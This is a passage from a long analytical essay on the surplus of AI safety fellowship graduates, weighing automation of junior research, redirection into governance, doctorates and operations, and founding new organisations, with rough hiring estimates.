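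Evidence from 2026 supports part of the commenter's prediction. Anthropic has experimented with "automated alignment researchers", copies of its Claude model that propose and test ideas. They worked on a problem with a numerical score, so they could check whether each attempt had succeeded. Much AI safety work has no such score, and researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress.

OpenAI (2026) announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Many mentors give new fellows this sort of task. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people still had to intervene in more than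 half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Outside researchers found a similar gap between running experiments and judging them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

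In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they are capable. The figure covers AI research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

These results suggest that AI will take over coding and running experiments before it takes over deciding which results to believe. Fellowships that mainly teach people to carry out a mentor's experiments are therefore the most exposed to automation. Kidd says that more MATS mentors now choose fellows mainly for that ability, while hiring managers expect to need less junior technical work. A reserve trained this way in 2026 might have the wrong skills by 2028, even if everyone in it had stayed in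 practice.

AI could also create work for people. If it produces large amounts of safety research, someone has to check the results, and a missed error could affect every later model whose developers rely on those results. Checking requires judgement, which researchers have usually acquired by doing the junior tasks that AI is taking over. Programmes could ask fellows to criticise AI-generated research that contains known errors, and measure how many they find. This would also show which fellows can find errors that the best models miss.

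Someone who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028 has little reason to train researchers for a surge in demand two years away. In the example of 100 trainees, if AI made half of the remaining reserve unnecessary, the expected gain would fall from 11 person-years to between 5 and 6. They could still support training for work that starts within months, or a reserve of people for policy and communications.

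Donations from Anthropic's shareholders may test that shorter horizon. The MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 will finish in the spring, at about the time many Anthropic employees can first sell or give away most of their shares. Few of those fellows will have lost their skills by then, and AI will have had only a few months to surpass them. They will still need donors to choose AI safety and employers to find people to supervise them.

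## Sending graduates into governance, academia and operations

Fellows who don't find a research post can look for other AI safety work, and several people in the field want programmes to encourage this. On the earlier estimates, 1,200 to 1,600 fellowship graduates will fail to find a job in the field in 2026. Whether redirecting them would help depends on how many people governance, universities and operations can take, and on whether people trained for research can do those jobs.

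### Governance

Governance jobs include policy research, lobbying, compliance work at AI companies and advising legislators. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on five earlier posts to list the skills these jobs require. People need to know how a particular government works and which of its agencies can act, build relationships across political divides, judge when a proposal has a chance, and accept partial wins. A technical fellowship teaches little of this. People rarely learn it from reading either, so employers often expect applicants to have interned in a government institution.

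A fellow's citizenship and willingness to move can matter as much as skill in getting a policy job. Work on American policy usually means living in Washington or spending long periods there, and European Union policy usually means Brussels. Some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. Suppose half of the fellows without jobs have the right citizenship, half of those would move to the capital, and a third of those willing to move have the interest and social skills. About 8% could then go into policy, or 100 to 130 people from the class of 2026. These shares are invented, and think tanks are less strict than governments about citizenship, but several mild requirements together exclude most people.

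The move also takes time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs. Someone who completed it and then joined the US government through one of the faster hiring routes would need six to nine months in total, or much longer if the job required a top-secret clearance.

Some people are trying to shorten the first step into policy work. *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer* describes the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical AI safety professionals. Its organisers plan to teach the basics of American AI policy and introduce participants to people who work on it. Eight days may be enough for participants to decide whether to pursue policy work, but the course won't satisfy an employer who wants government experience.

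Redirected researchers would also face a lot of competition. The 2025 count included about 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. If that group grows by 25% a year and 5 to 10% of its members leave, it has 150 to 175 openings a year. Zurek guesses that graduates number in the mid-hundreds. If that means 400 to 600, there are two to four graduates for each opening. Adding the 100 to 130 redirected fellows would raise that to between three and five. If governments and companies outside the count offered another 150 to 175 openings, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 to 2.4.

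Part of the apparent surplus of researchers consists of people who have already chosen governance. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, Kairos and Constellation include fellows at IAPS and at GovAI, a governance research centre, in their estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. Their estimate of 300 non-research fellows includes those at Horizon and Talos, which prepare people for policy careers.

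Governance programmes don't lack applicants either. One round of the IAPS fellowship drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours. Zurek found that most governance fellowships had plenty of applicants, but that at least a few still left places unfilled. More applicants will help these programmes only if some are better than the ones they now reject.

A few technical fellows would probably be good hires for governance employers. Unpublished data that Zurek saw suggest a strong need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. A former MATS fellow could meet the first need after some policy training. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone who couldn't tell a good safety test from a bad one, the gain could be large even though the number of posts stays the same. But Zurek is least confident about this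 part of her review, and the fullest public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023.

Governance work can also fail without anyone noticing. A grantmaker told Zurek that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even advocates learn little about which of their actions helped. A redirected fellow could therefore spend years on a policy without finding out whether it reduced any risk.

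The field may also be turning away people who already have the experience it wants. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had said former government employees are too rigid for AI safety work. If that attitude is common, changing it would bring in institutional knowledge faster than teaching it to machine learning researchers.

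### A doctorate as paid research

A doctorate typically provides three or four years of funded research in Britain and five or more in the United States. It also trains potential supervisors and gives them a qualification that employers outside AI safety recognise. A fellowship is too short to do much of this.

Specialised centres can take only a small share of the surplus graduates. The University of York, for example, hosts a centre for doctoral training in safe AI systems. Assuming such a centre admits a dozen students a year, the field would need 100 to 130 centres to take everyone who finds no job in 2026.

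Ordinary departments have many more places. A student who joins a machine learning group and works on AI safety probably displaces someone who would have studied another subject, so AI safety gains a researcher. The university or a public funder may also pay, leaving AI safety donors with more money for other things. For both reasons, a doctorate compares well with a second fellowship. But the student needs a supervisor who will accept the topic, and usually academic grades and references that a fellowship alone doesn't supply. Many departments admit students once a year, so someone who just misses the deadline may wait well over a year to start.

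Doctorates could eventually ease the shortage of supervisors. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students, although one who cares little for mentoring won't train many. Suppose 100 fellows start doctorates each year, and 60 finish and stay in AI safety. If each supervises two newcomers, every cohort adds supervision for 120 people, about a third of the field's estimated openings in a year. But a cohort that starts in autumn 2027 and takes four years won't finish until 2031.

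Short timelines make that delay a serious drawback for anyone who already has a job offer. Suppose a doctoral student produces half as much as an employed junior researcher for four years, then twice that researcher's starting output. The employed researcher improves too, reaching 1.5 times their starting output after four years. The student graduates two years of junior-level output behind and needs four more years to catch up. On these invented figures, taking the job is better for the field unless human researchers still matter in eight years.

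For a graduate without a safety job offer, the alternative to a doctorate is unrelated work, and the doctorate is the better option from the first year. The student can also leave if a good safety job appears. A graduate who would otherwise spend another year applying for jobs therefore has a reasonable case for a doctorate even under short AI timelines, provided the research is useful before the thesis is finished.

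Kairos (2026) gives a reason to prefer faster routes. It used to estimate that the most promising participants in SPAR, its mentored research programme, took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because more of them make risky moves such as leaving university. But the estimate covers perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants, who are the least likely to need a doctorate to give them somewhere to keep working.

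A doctorate can also draw people away from AI safety. Supervisors and journals may reward work that does little to reduce risk, and an AI company may hire the graduate only for their machine learning skills. Graduates can find other jobs if AI safety has no work for them, but this also makes it less certain that the field will gain a supervisor from training them.

### How entry programmes favour researchers

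Operations looks more promising because employers say they can't fill the posts. Chris Clay, who collected the LinkedIn data on fellows, argued in 2025 that the way people enter the field contributes to this shortage. He had spent six months applying unsuccessfully to fellowships after finishing a selective programme for school students. By his count, only three of the more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships served people who didn't want to do research. Those three were the hardest to get into, with acceptance rates of 2% or less.

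Clay thinks the imbalance sustains itself. Research fellows are more likely than rejected applicants to stay in the field, so they later fill many of its policy and management posts, in jobs that often use their second-best skills. Newcomers notice who succeeds and apply for research fellowships too. Employers come to treat a fellowship as proof of commitment to AI safety, which disadvantages people without one. Clay suggests that someone in the 94th percentile for research would probably not get a fellowship but could easily be in the 99th for advocacy or government work.

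To show how this affects hiring, Clay imagines two candidates for a senior job managing people. One went through MATS and rose from researcher to research manager. The other has a business degree, has managed people at a technology company and has spent spare time on AI safety. He expects many employers to see the MATS graduate as more committed.

A commenter with long hiring experience would also choose the MATS graduate, but for a different reason. The commenter had trained technical people to be adequate managers but didn't think a business graduate could learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. The commenter also found commitment easy to recognise and had hired several people who looked less committed than either of Clay's candidates.

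This reply weakens Clay's account of why employers favour researchers, but part of it supports him. The commenter thought that two or three of four successful candidates might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out. That mistake is less likely with a candidate from a familiar fellowship than with one who has an equally good record in an unfamiliar profession.

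### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation called competent generalists one of the largest talent gaps in AI safety. They counted about 20 research fellowships and seven other programmes, which train journalists, entrepreneurs, policy staff, communicators and organisers of university groups. Few of the 300 fellows in those seven programmes learn to run an organisation, and most of the organisers still intend to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the existing routes into fieldbuilding lead to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

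Whether there is a shortage depends on the number of jobs as well as the number of trainees. Suppose the field has 3,000 researchers and 300 people in other roles, which fits the rough figures from Kairos and Constellation. Programmes would then train about 0.7 or 0.8 new researchers for each existing one, and one new non-researcher for each existing one, so there would be slightly more training outside research relative to the number of jobs. The comparison of 2,500 with 300 therefore can't establish a shortage without evidence from vacancies.

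The evidence from vacancies is stronger. Kairos and Constellation report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract five or fewer qualified applicants among hundreds of applications. They rely on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and they don't name the employers. Both were also promoting a new residency for generalists.

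Their definition of a qualified applicant explains much of the gap. They want general competence, strong commitment to the mission and more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. They apply this standard to "soft ops", such as running programmes or managing talent, because they think someone without knowledge of the field will miss good opportunities. They don't apply it to "hard ops" (finance, law and human resources), where an experienced outsider can usually do the job.

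Suppose 300 people apply for such a post and 60 of them could do the practical work. If a third of the 60 are strongly committed to reducing AI risk, 20 remain. If one in eight of those knows AI safety well, the employer has two or three suitable candidates. An employer willing to teach new staff about AI safety would have 20. On these invented figures, the shortage comes mainly from requiring prior knowledge.

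Applicants seldom hear this explanation. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* describes a May 2026 BlueDot panel for aspiring generalists, where people recently rejected from the new residency asked why recruiters were so selective if they were short of talent. The panellists advised them to produce visible work and show that they took existential risk seriously. The author, who helps run a university AI safety group, thought the advice was useful but didn't answer the question.

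Employers have another reason to be cautious about beginners. A commenter on Clay's argument suggested that a poor research project usually wastes a mentor's time, whereas poor operations work can damage the whole organisation. Clay replied that he had heard the same from employers. A payroll error, for instance, harms all staff immediately.

Employers may be selecting some candidates badly. *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?* was written by people funding their own move into the field, and draws on seven interviews with staff at AI safety organisations and one written reply. They found no shared standard for these jobs, so an applicant could be a strong candidate for one employer and a weak one for another. Some employers put commitment first and expected to teach the rest, while others put professional skill first and assumed that anyone willing to accept the field's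 pay and insecurity must care about it.

Most interviewees found staff mainly through personal connections. They also said applicants' use of language models had made written applications less informative. One small research organisation no longer saw operations hiring as a major problem, because it had filled its last vacancy through a referral. The shortage may therefore be severe for new or fast-growing organisations and mild for those with good contacts. The interviews covered mainly fieldbuilding and governance organisations, so they provide little evidence about technical ones.

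### How many generalists the field can use

Even a severe shortage of generalists is small compared with the number of research graduates. If 300 people work as generalists, 25% growth and departures of 5 to 10% create 90 to 105 openings a year. If research fellows who had found no job filled every opening, 6 to 9% of them would get work. With 500 generalists, the share would still be below 15%.

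Many of the openings also require experience. Zurek thinks senior operations staff are especially scarce, because employers mostly find either committed juniors or experienced people with little commitment to the mission. Of ten posts that Kairos advertised, six were in its senior pay band, which starts at $140,000. The other four started at $105,000, so operations work need not mean low pay. However, 80,000 Hours says the median technical role pays more than the median fieldbuilding role.

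Grantmaking is an even smaller field. A former grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and that they miss good opportunities because they lack time. Doubling their number would create at most 60 jobs. The new grantmakers could have an outsized effect if they helped donors spend new money well, but hiring them would barely reduce the surplus.

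Zurek notes that a good head of operations can also allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. If 30 organisations each filled such a post and then hired three more researchers, they would create 90 research jobs, about a quarter of the field's estimated annual openings. Filling a few senior posts could therefore help unemployed research fellows more than retraining them for junior operations work.

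Moving surplus fellows into fieldbuilding gives them jobs recruiting others, which may make next year's surplus larger. A commenter on *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* had heard people compare the field to a pyramid scheme, in which the easiest way to get paid is to persuade others to join. The commenter didn't think anyone was acting in bad faith, but worried that people who run training programmes were losing touch with the work they train others for.

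Fieldbuilders can also find it hard to move into other work. 80,000 Hours says people move more easily from research or policy into fieldbuilding than the other way, and that employers outside AI safety may not value the experience. Someone who organised a fellowship has managed budgets and people, which other employers want, but they may have to explain what the fellowship was for. The difficulty of moving will matter a great deal if funding falls and programmes close.

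### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation designed the Generator Residency to give generalists the proof of ability that researchers get from a fellowship. It brought 27 people to Berkeley from mid-June to late August 2026 and offered $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first few weeks proposing projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project with a budget and a mentor. Some could continue for another three months.

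The projects gave residents practical work to show employers. One project was a directory that lets organisations share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. Another involved developing workshops for new managers, based on interviews with more than ten managers at AI safety organisations. Other residents worked directly for possible employers, for example as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation or as a recruiter at METR, which tests AI models. These placements serve as long work trials, so they address employers' reluctance to trust untested juniors with operations.

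The project list also gives some support to the worry that training feeds more training. Of the 25 residents it names, at least 15 worked mainly on recruiting, teaching or matching people. That is natural for a programme run by two fieldbuilding organisations, but it means a successful cohort could increase the supply of newcomers faster than it increases employers' ability to use them.

The residency aims to place a majority of its job-seeking residents in full-time roles within twelve months, a deadline that falls in August 2027. If all 27 want jobs, a majority is 14, more than the five to ten generalists a year that the older routes supplied. Kairos already called the cohort successful when recruiting someone to lead the next one, but it gave no placement figures. It has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes, so the residency model will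 probably expand before the placement results are known.

Placements alone won't show whether the residency helped residents get their jobs. Gen Stream, a one-week programme in London for about 15 junior generalists, describes Generator as built for people who are already experienced, though it has an interest in drawing that contrast. If that is right, employers might have hired many of the residents anyway. Kairos and Constellation could check by tracking whether applicants who narrowly missed a place found similar jobs.

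Gen Stream is a quicker way to test ability. Its participants complete an assessed work trial on the second day and later build something for a partner organisation. A week is too short to show whether someone can run a programme for a year, but it may be long enough for a disappointed researcher to find out whether they like the work. The programme is at an early stage, and a cohort may not go ahead if too few suitable people apply.

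### Retraining graduates or recruiting different people

Research fellows who have graduated know the field and usually have someone who can vouch for them. Most lack operations experience, and many don't want the work. Kairos and Constellation say that few research fellows have gone on to other roles, and that the fellowships are better at turning undecided people into researchers than at moving aspiring researchers into other work. A fellow who takes an operations job as a stopgap may leave when a research post opens. One organisation told the interviewers that it lost much of its operational knowledge when staff left.

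Experienced outsiders lack knowledge of AI safety. Several people interviewed for *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?* said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about it for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. They described one newcomer who learned enough in weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. The participant with the most hiring experience considered a non-profit background the best sign of a good operations hire.

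A commenter on the study who used to run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand doubted that people could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter thought outsiders might learn a summary of the field's disagreements and mistake it for understanding. That risk matters more for someone choosing which projects to fund than for someone arranging visas and leases. The study's participants disagreed about what research managers need. One insisted on research experience, while another considered seniority more important.

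For jobs that depend on technical judgement, retraining researchers looks easier than teaching technical skills to non-technical people. A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics once tried the latter at an organisation linked to effective altruism, and all the students dropped out. The teacher thinks organisations can train technical people to lead by gradually giving them more responsibility, but can't train non-technical leaders to do technical work. This is one person's experience with one group, though it is consistent with the hiring manager's preference for the MATS graduate.

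Other jobs need little technical judgement, and people outside the field already do similar work. *AI Safety Needs Generalists* gives the example of Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research and came from consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who spent ten years as a school principal and then moved into a full-time AI safety role over about a year. Both people succeeded, so their examples show that the move is possible but not how often it works.

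Fieldbuilders may be easier to find outside the field than recruiters assume. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders existed outside the AI safety community. A commenter objected that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of organisers. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has recruited members for more than a century. Zurek replied that these organisers are hard to locate because they share no job title or professional network. A recruiter could search for them by employer, which seems no harder than sorting through hundreds of unsuitable applications.

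People from outside the field may also want different things from it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that trains video creators to explain AI risks to a wide audience. Its co-founder, Akshyae Singh, thinks the field communicates badly with non-technical people. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a broader movement would lose its focus on existential risk and damage its experts' credibility. His concern applies more to communicators, who shape what the public hears, than to accountants.

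The cost of each approach depends on whether the person has already been trained. The fellowship money for last year's graduates is already spent, and a week's trial or a few months in a residency costs little by comparison. But it makes no sense to spend perhaps $60,000 training someone from next year's intake in research and then pay again to teach them operations. Programmes could instead give some of next year's places to people who want operations work from the start. There are 90 to 105 openings a year for generalists, so about 100 places would be enough, or 4 to 5% of the research fellowships planned for 2026. Employers would first have to agree on what those people need to learn, since they currently disagree about whom they would hire.

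## Sending graduates to found new organisations

A graduate who founds an organisation may create several jobs instead of filling an existing one in research, policy or operations. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* points out that an organisation and all its posts might never exist without its founder. The commenter adds that new organisations can make room for people with policy or operational backgrounds who don't suit a field centred on research.

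### Two arguments for more founders

Marius Hobbhahn published *There should be more AI safety orgs* in 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, and warned that this made him biased. He thought people should normally join an existing organisation, learn from its staff and help it grow. But he believed the applicants in Apollo's hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could do useful work within a month of starting, and the higher figure includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for the estimate and relied on his impressions of rejected candidates.

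Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed. Many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety, and they could take what they learned to another safety employer. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a full group. If half of these full groups lasted and each then employed six people, donors would have spent about $170,000 to $500,000 per lasting job, excluding later salaries. Donors would also get a year of research from each group.

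Hobbhahn also argued, more speculatively, that the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold if making AI safe were as big a job as building the atomic bomb, which took about 130,000 people, or landing on the Moon, which took about 400,000. He wanted to plan for transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, which he thought would require the field to grow tenfold every two years. He doubted that existing organisations could manage that. On the estimates given earlier, the field less than tripled between 2022 and 2025.

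Hobbhahn also considered independent research a poor substitute for a job, because few people with families would take the risk. Independent research was still common in late 2024. When MATS followed up with 36 fellows from one of its extension programmes, a third were doing it, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd focuses more on incentives. He declares a conflict of interest as a founder and fieldbuilder himself. He says that researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so people who could found organisations choose research. He adds that the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy launching companies and courting investors. Kidd wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and career advisers to treat founding as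 a main path. Neel Nanda replied that founding an organisation already brings fairly high status, at least once it has some momentum.

### Thirty jobs from a hundred graduates

Suppose 10 of every 100 graduates each found an organisation, half of the organisations survive for two years, and each survivor employs six people besides its founder. This creates 30 jobs. If fellowship graduates get half of them, as in the earlier estimate for the whole field, 15 of the other graduates find work. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

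| Change to the example | Organisations left after two years | Jobs created | Jobs for fellowship graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Only a quarter survive | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Graduates found organisations in pairs | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Graduates work in pairs and a quarter survive | 1.25 | 7.5 | About 4 |
| Each survivor employs 20 people | 5 | 100 | 50 |

Half may be too high, because a new organisation has few people who can supervise a beginner. In the June 2026 tally of vacancies, only 6% of roles were open to early-career applicants. At that rate, about two of the 30 jobs would be open to newcomers.

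MATS reported that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded "active" start-ups in AI safety or security. It is hard to work out the number of organisations from this figure because several alumni may have co-founded the same start-up. The figure also can't give a survival rate, because "active" excludes start-ups that closed. In an appeal for donations, Kidd described the 10% as founders of "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include a team inside an existing employer.

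There seem to be no published figures on how many of these start-ups have closed or how many people the rest employ. The later figure from MATS, around 10% of 446 alumni, is about 45 people. If they worked in pairs, they founded about 22 organisations over four years, or five or six a year. The rate varies a lot between cohorts. The winter 2022–23 cohort of 58 people included the founders of Apollo and Timaeus, another research organisation, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. One of the 36 people in the later extension cohort had co-founded an organisation by the time of the follow-up.

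MATS graduates are also a poor guide to other graduates. If one in ten of the 2,000 research fellows finishing in 2026 founded an organisation, there would be 200 new ones. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek guesses that people found "low tens" of AI safety organisations a year. If that means 10 to 40, 200 would be five to twenty times the present rate. At the earlier assumption of $200,000 per post, the 100 organisations that survived, each with a founder and six staff, would cost $140 million a year. That is nearly as much as Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025.

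New organisations also compete with existing ones for money. If half the money for the 30 jobs would otherwise have paid for similar jobs elsewhere, the net gain is 15 jobs. Founders therefore add the most jobs when they bring in investors or donors new to the field, or when existing organisations can't make good use of more money.

### Growing the employers that already exist

Oliver Habryka thinks many more people should found organisations, but he considers the arguments in *AI safety undervalues founders* weak. He says someone who only wants the field to grow could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research non-profit FAR, because large organisations like these can absorb a great many people. He believes expanding many of them would do harm, though he notes that Kidd disagrees. Kidd replied that a great founder would still do more for the field's growth by starting a research organisation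 or training programme.

A commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* once agreed with Habryka's point about growth, because existing organisations already have managers and operations staff, but changed their mind after talking to several such organisations. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one project's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others. Hobbhahn noted that Redwood Research set out to grow fairly quickly and then decided to shrink again. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, a plan for a programme to help founders, also says that growth is difficult and not always right for an organisation.

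Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggested forming new groups inside existing organisations, under the same leadership. The commenter feared that independent groups would leak dangerous information, accidentally speed up AI development and conflict with one another. A group inside a larger organisation would also avoid the cost of separate accounts, payroll and hiring. This makes it a better option than a new organisation when an established employer likes the project and has managers to spare, but it doesn't help people whose ideas no established employer wants to pursue.

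### Founders without experience in the field

Nanda generally advises people to work in AI safety before founding an organisation. He says founders must constantly judge what is worth doing, without a mentor to defer to and often without clear signs when they are wrong. If they judge badly, the organisation will probably be mediocre. He thinks most attempts to found organisations that study the internal workings of AI models are doomed, and he struggles to name a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

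Apollo is one possible counterexample from the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. When someone asked whether Apollo had such a person at the start, the answer was Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began. Another commenter noted that Akin's LinkedIn profile showed no earlier work in AI safety. Apollo may therefore show that a young researcher and an experienced manager can succeed together.

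Kidd replied to Nanda by citing Nanda's own career. Nanda had published relatively few papers and had no significant mentoring experience when MATS first approached him about becoming a mentor, and Kidd now ranks him among the field's most influential mentors. But mentoring in a programme that somebody else runs is easier than founding one. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, but he thinks founders can learn other work, such as fieldbuilding, advocacy and product development, on the job, and that the bar "might be surprisingly low". His fieldbuilding examples, including himself, had all worked with effective altruism groups or organisations first, so they fit Nanda's advice better than Kidd's.

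In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn proposed that two to five people could learn by repeating or extending someone else's research together for six months, and disband if it went badly. They wouldn't need an original research plan at the start. This limits how much is lost if the group fails, but someone still has to judge whether its work is any good.

Funders were more cautious. Replying to Hobbhahn in 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training or doctorate. She said grants to new organisations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, had often led to complications. At the time, she was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical research. Zurek reports that the team recently tripled in a year.

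Would-be founders outside research face much the same obstacle as generalists looking for jobs. Zurek says that incubators and donors usually want the credibility people earn in selective research programmes, and that these programmes reject most of these founders. Someone who has just finished a research fellowship has part of what funders look for, but if employers keep rejecting them, they will probably struggle to persuade donors too.

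Even strong researchers may neglect the other parts of running an organisation. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* describes founders who end up coordinating everything themselves, when an early operations hire would let them return to research. Its author does this kind of work, and so has an interest in the advice. Kidd also recommends pairing operational and technical founders. The shortage of experienced operations staff could make such partners hard to find, though Hobbhahn reported in 2023 that plenty of good people wanted these jobs.

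### What investors and donors reward

Private investment could create jobs without taking money from other AI safety organisations. But a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that few useful ideas in AI safety can attract investors, so founders will waste effort on products that sound good and do little. Habryka expects young founders to build training environments, which are tasks that AI companies use to train their models through rewards. He thinks these would mostly make models more capable and probably make matters worse, though he isn't confident of that.

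Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become highly profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. Kidd's comparison doesn't show what the next founders will do, since most of the 150 organisations presumably started before that market existed. Another commenter thought some training environments would reduce the risk, for example by making models lie less, so that developers could more easily notice when a lie mattered.

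Founders of non-profits face similar pressure. One commenter argued that founders in AI safety who want to grow quickly will tend to do whatever pleases donors and AI companies or earns local prestige, because these take the place of customers. The commenter was more hopeful about people who reluctantly become founders because they see more research that needs doing than they can do themselves.

Seeking approval may also lead founders to copy existing organisations. A commenter warned against starting "the 5th evals company", another organisation that tests what AI models can do. In the commenter's view, founders should work on a problem that everyone else has missed, and they are unlikely to find it by asking incubators and investors what to build. Kidd answered that only three or four AI safety organisations of a decent size do such tests, and that new ones could specialise in areas such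 as biological risks or manipulation. His argument is persuasive for testing, because AI developers keep releasing new models that need it. An organisation that copies another can also employ as many people as an original one. But where existing groups already cover the work, adding another mainly divides the same donations among more managers.

### When failures do harm

Investors can back many risky companies because they lose at most what they put in, and a few big successes can pay for the failures. Cleo, another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that this reasoning fails in AI safety, where an organisation can do as much harm as good. Suppose eight of ten new organisations achieve nothing, one does 20 units of good and one does 30 units of harm. Together, they leave the world 10 units worse off. Cleo concludes that AI safety founders should be risk-averse.

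Kidd thinks a start-up would struggle to do much harm, because so much money already goes into making AI more capable. The two exceptions he names are a new company building frontier models and a destructive advocacy group. In 2023 Hobbhahn thought organisations with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the frontier. He suggested that funders choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and that organisations consult trusted outsiders before publishing risky research.

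However, the exceptions could outweigh everything else. Habryka considers the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind the central examples of founders in AI safety, followed by those of Mechanize. Former staff of the research group Epoch AI started Mechanize to automate the whole economy. Anyone who believes these companies made the world more dangerous has reason to worry about founders in general. But a small training programme or testing group is very unlikely to become a frontier AI company, so funders can avoid most of this risk by looking closely at what a founder plans to build.

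### What incubators have published

Incubators help people turn an idea into an organisation. Catalyze Impact, a non-profit incubator, introduces founders to co-founders, advisers and donors. More than 200 people applied to its pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25, and 11 organisations came out of it. Participants estimated that the programme had either made it possible to found their organisation or sped up their progress by 11 months on average, though their organisations might have found help elsewhere. In a later overview of the 11, Catalyze Impact said only that "a number" had received initial funding.

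Seldon Labs runs a for-profit programme for companies in AI security and related areas. It says the companies in its first group together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. Asked what difference Seldon had made, its co-founder Esben Kran said it was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of $10 million. He also credited Seldon with one company's successful funding round and with blocking a predatory investor. According to Seldon, a second group of six teams was due in April 2026 to present products including automated cyber defence for critical infrastructure.

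If those six teams and Catalyze's 11 organisations all survived and employed six people each, they would provide about 100 jobs. That is one job for every 12 to 16 of the 2026 fellowship graduates who will probably not find one.

Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. She guesses that fewer than the "low tens" of organisations founded each year survive and that perhaps just a few have much impact. Besides Catalyze and Seldon, she lists the Constellation Incubator, Halcyon Futures and BlueDot as supporting founders, but she knows of no incubator that has published evidence of a shortage of promising founders. She suspects the field could use more founders, but says it may already have enough and lack the infrastructure to support them.

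Catalyze named a lack of talented founders as the key bottleneck when it advertised for staff in 2025, but gave no data. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, an April 2026 announcement of a web page for founders, says that a lack of organisations is at least partly holding back AI safety. The page exists largely because Kidd suggested it, so the announcement adds little independent support to his argument.

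### Graduates who could found something

The argument for founding applies best to graduates who already have experience relevant to the organisation they want to start. Someone who led a machine learning team before a fellowship, or ran a large student group before moving into fieldbuilding, may be ready soon after graduating. Most people on their first research project are not ready to lead, but they could join a founding team, since Nanda accepts that people without much AI safety expertise can be co-founders if someone else on the team has it.

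Some people who want to found an organisation mainly want colleagues. A commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* had managed a team in industry, then spent about a year and a half on independent research while many AI safety employers rejected him. He was tired of working alone and offered to start an organisation around his own ideas. He later added the post had led him to a good position.

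A realistic number of founders would help only a small share of other graduates. If 2% of 2,000 graduates founded organisations in pairs, there would be 20 new organisations. If half of these survived and employed six people each, they would create 60 jobs. Fellowship graduates might get 30 of them, enough for about 2% of those who would otherwise have no job in the field. Programmes could still gain from supporting these few founders well, but they have no good reason to encourage every graduate without a job to start an organisation.

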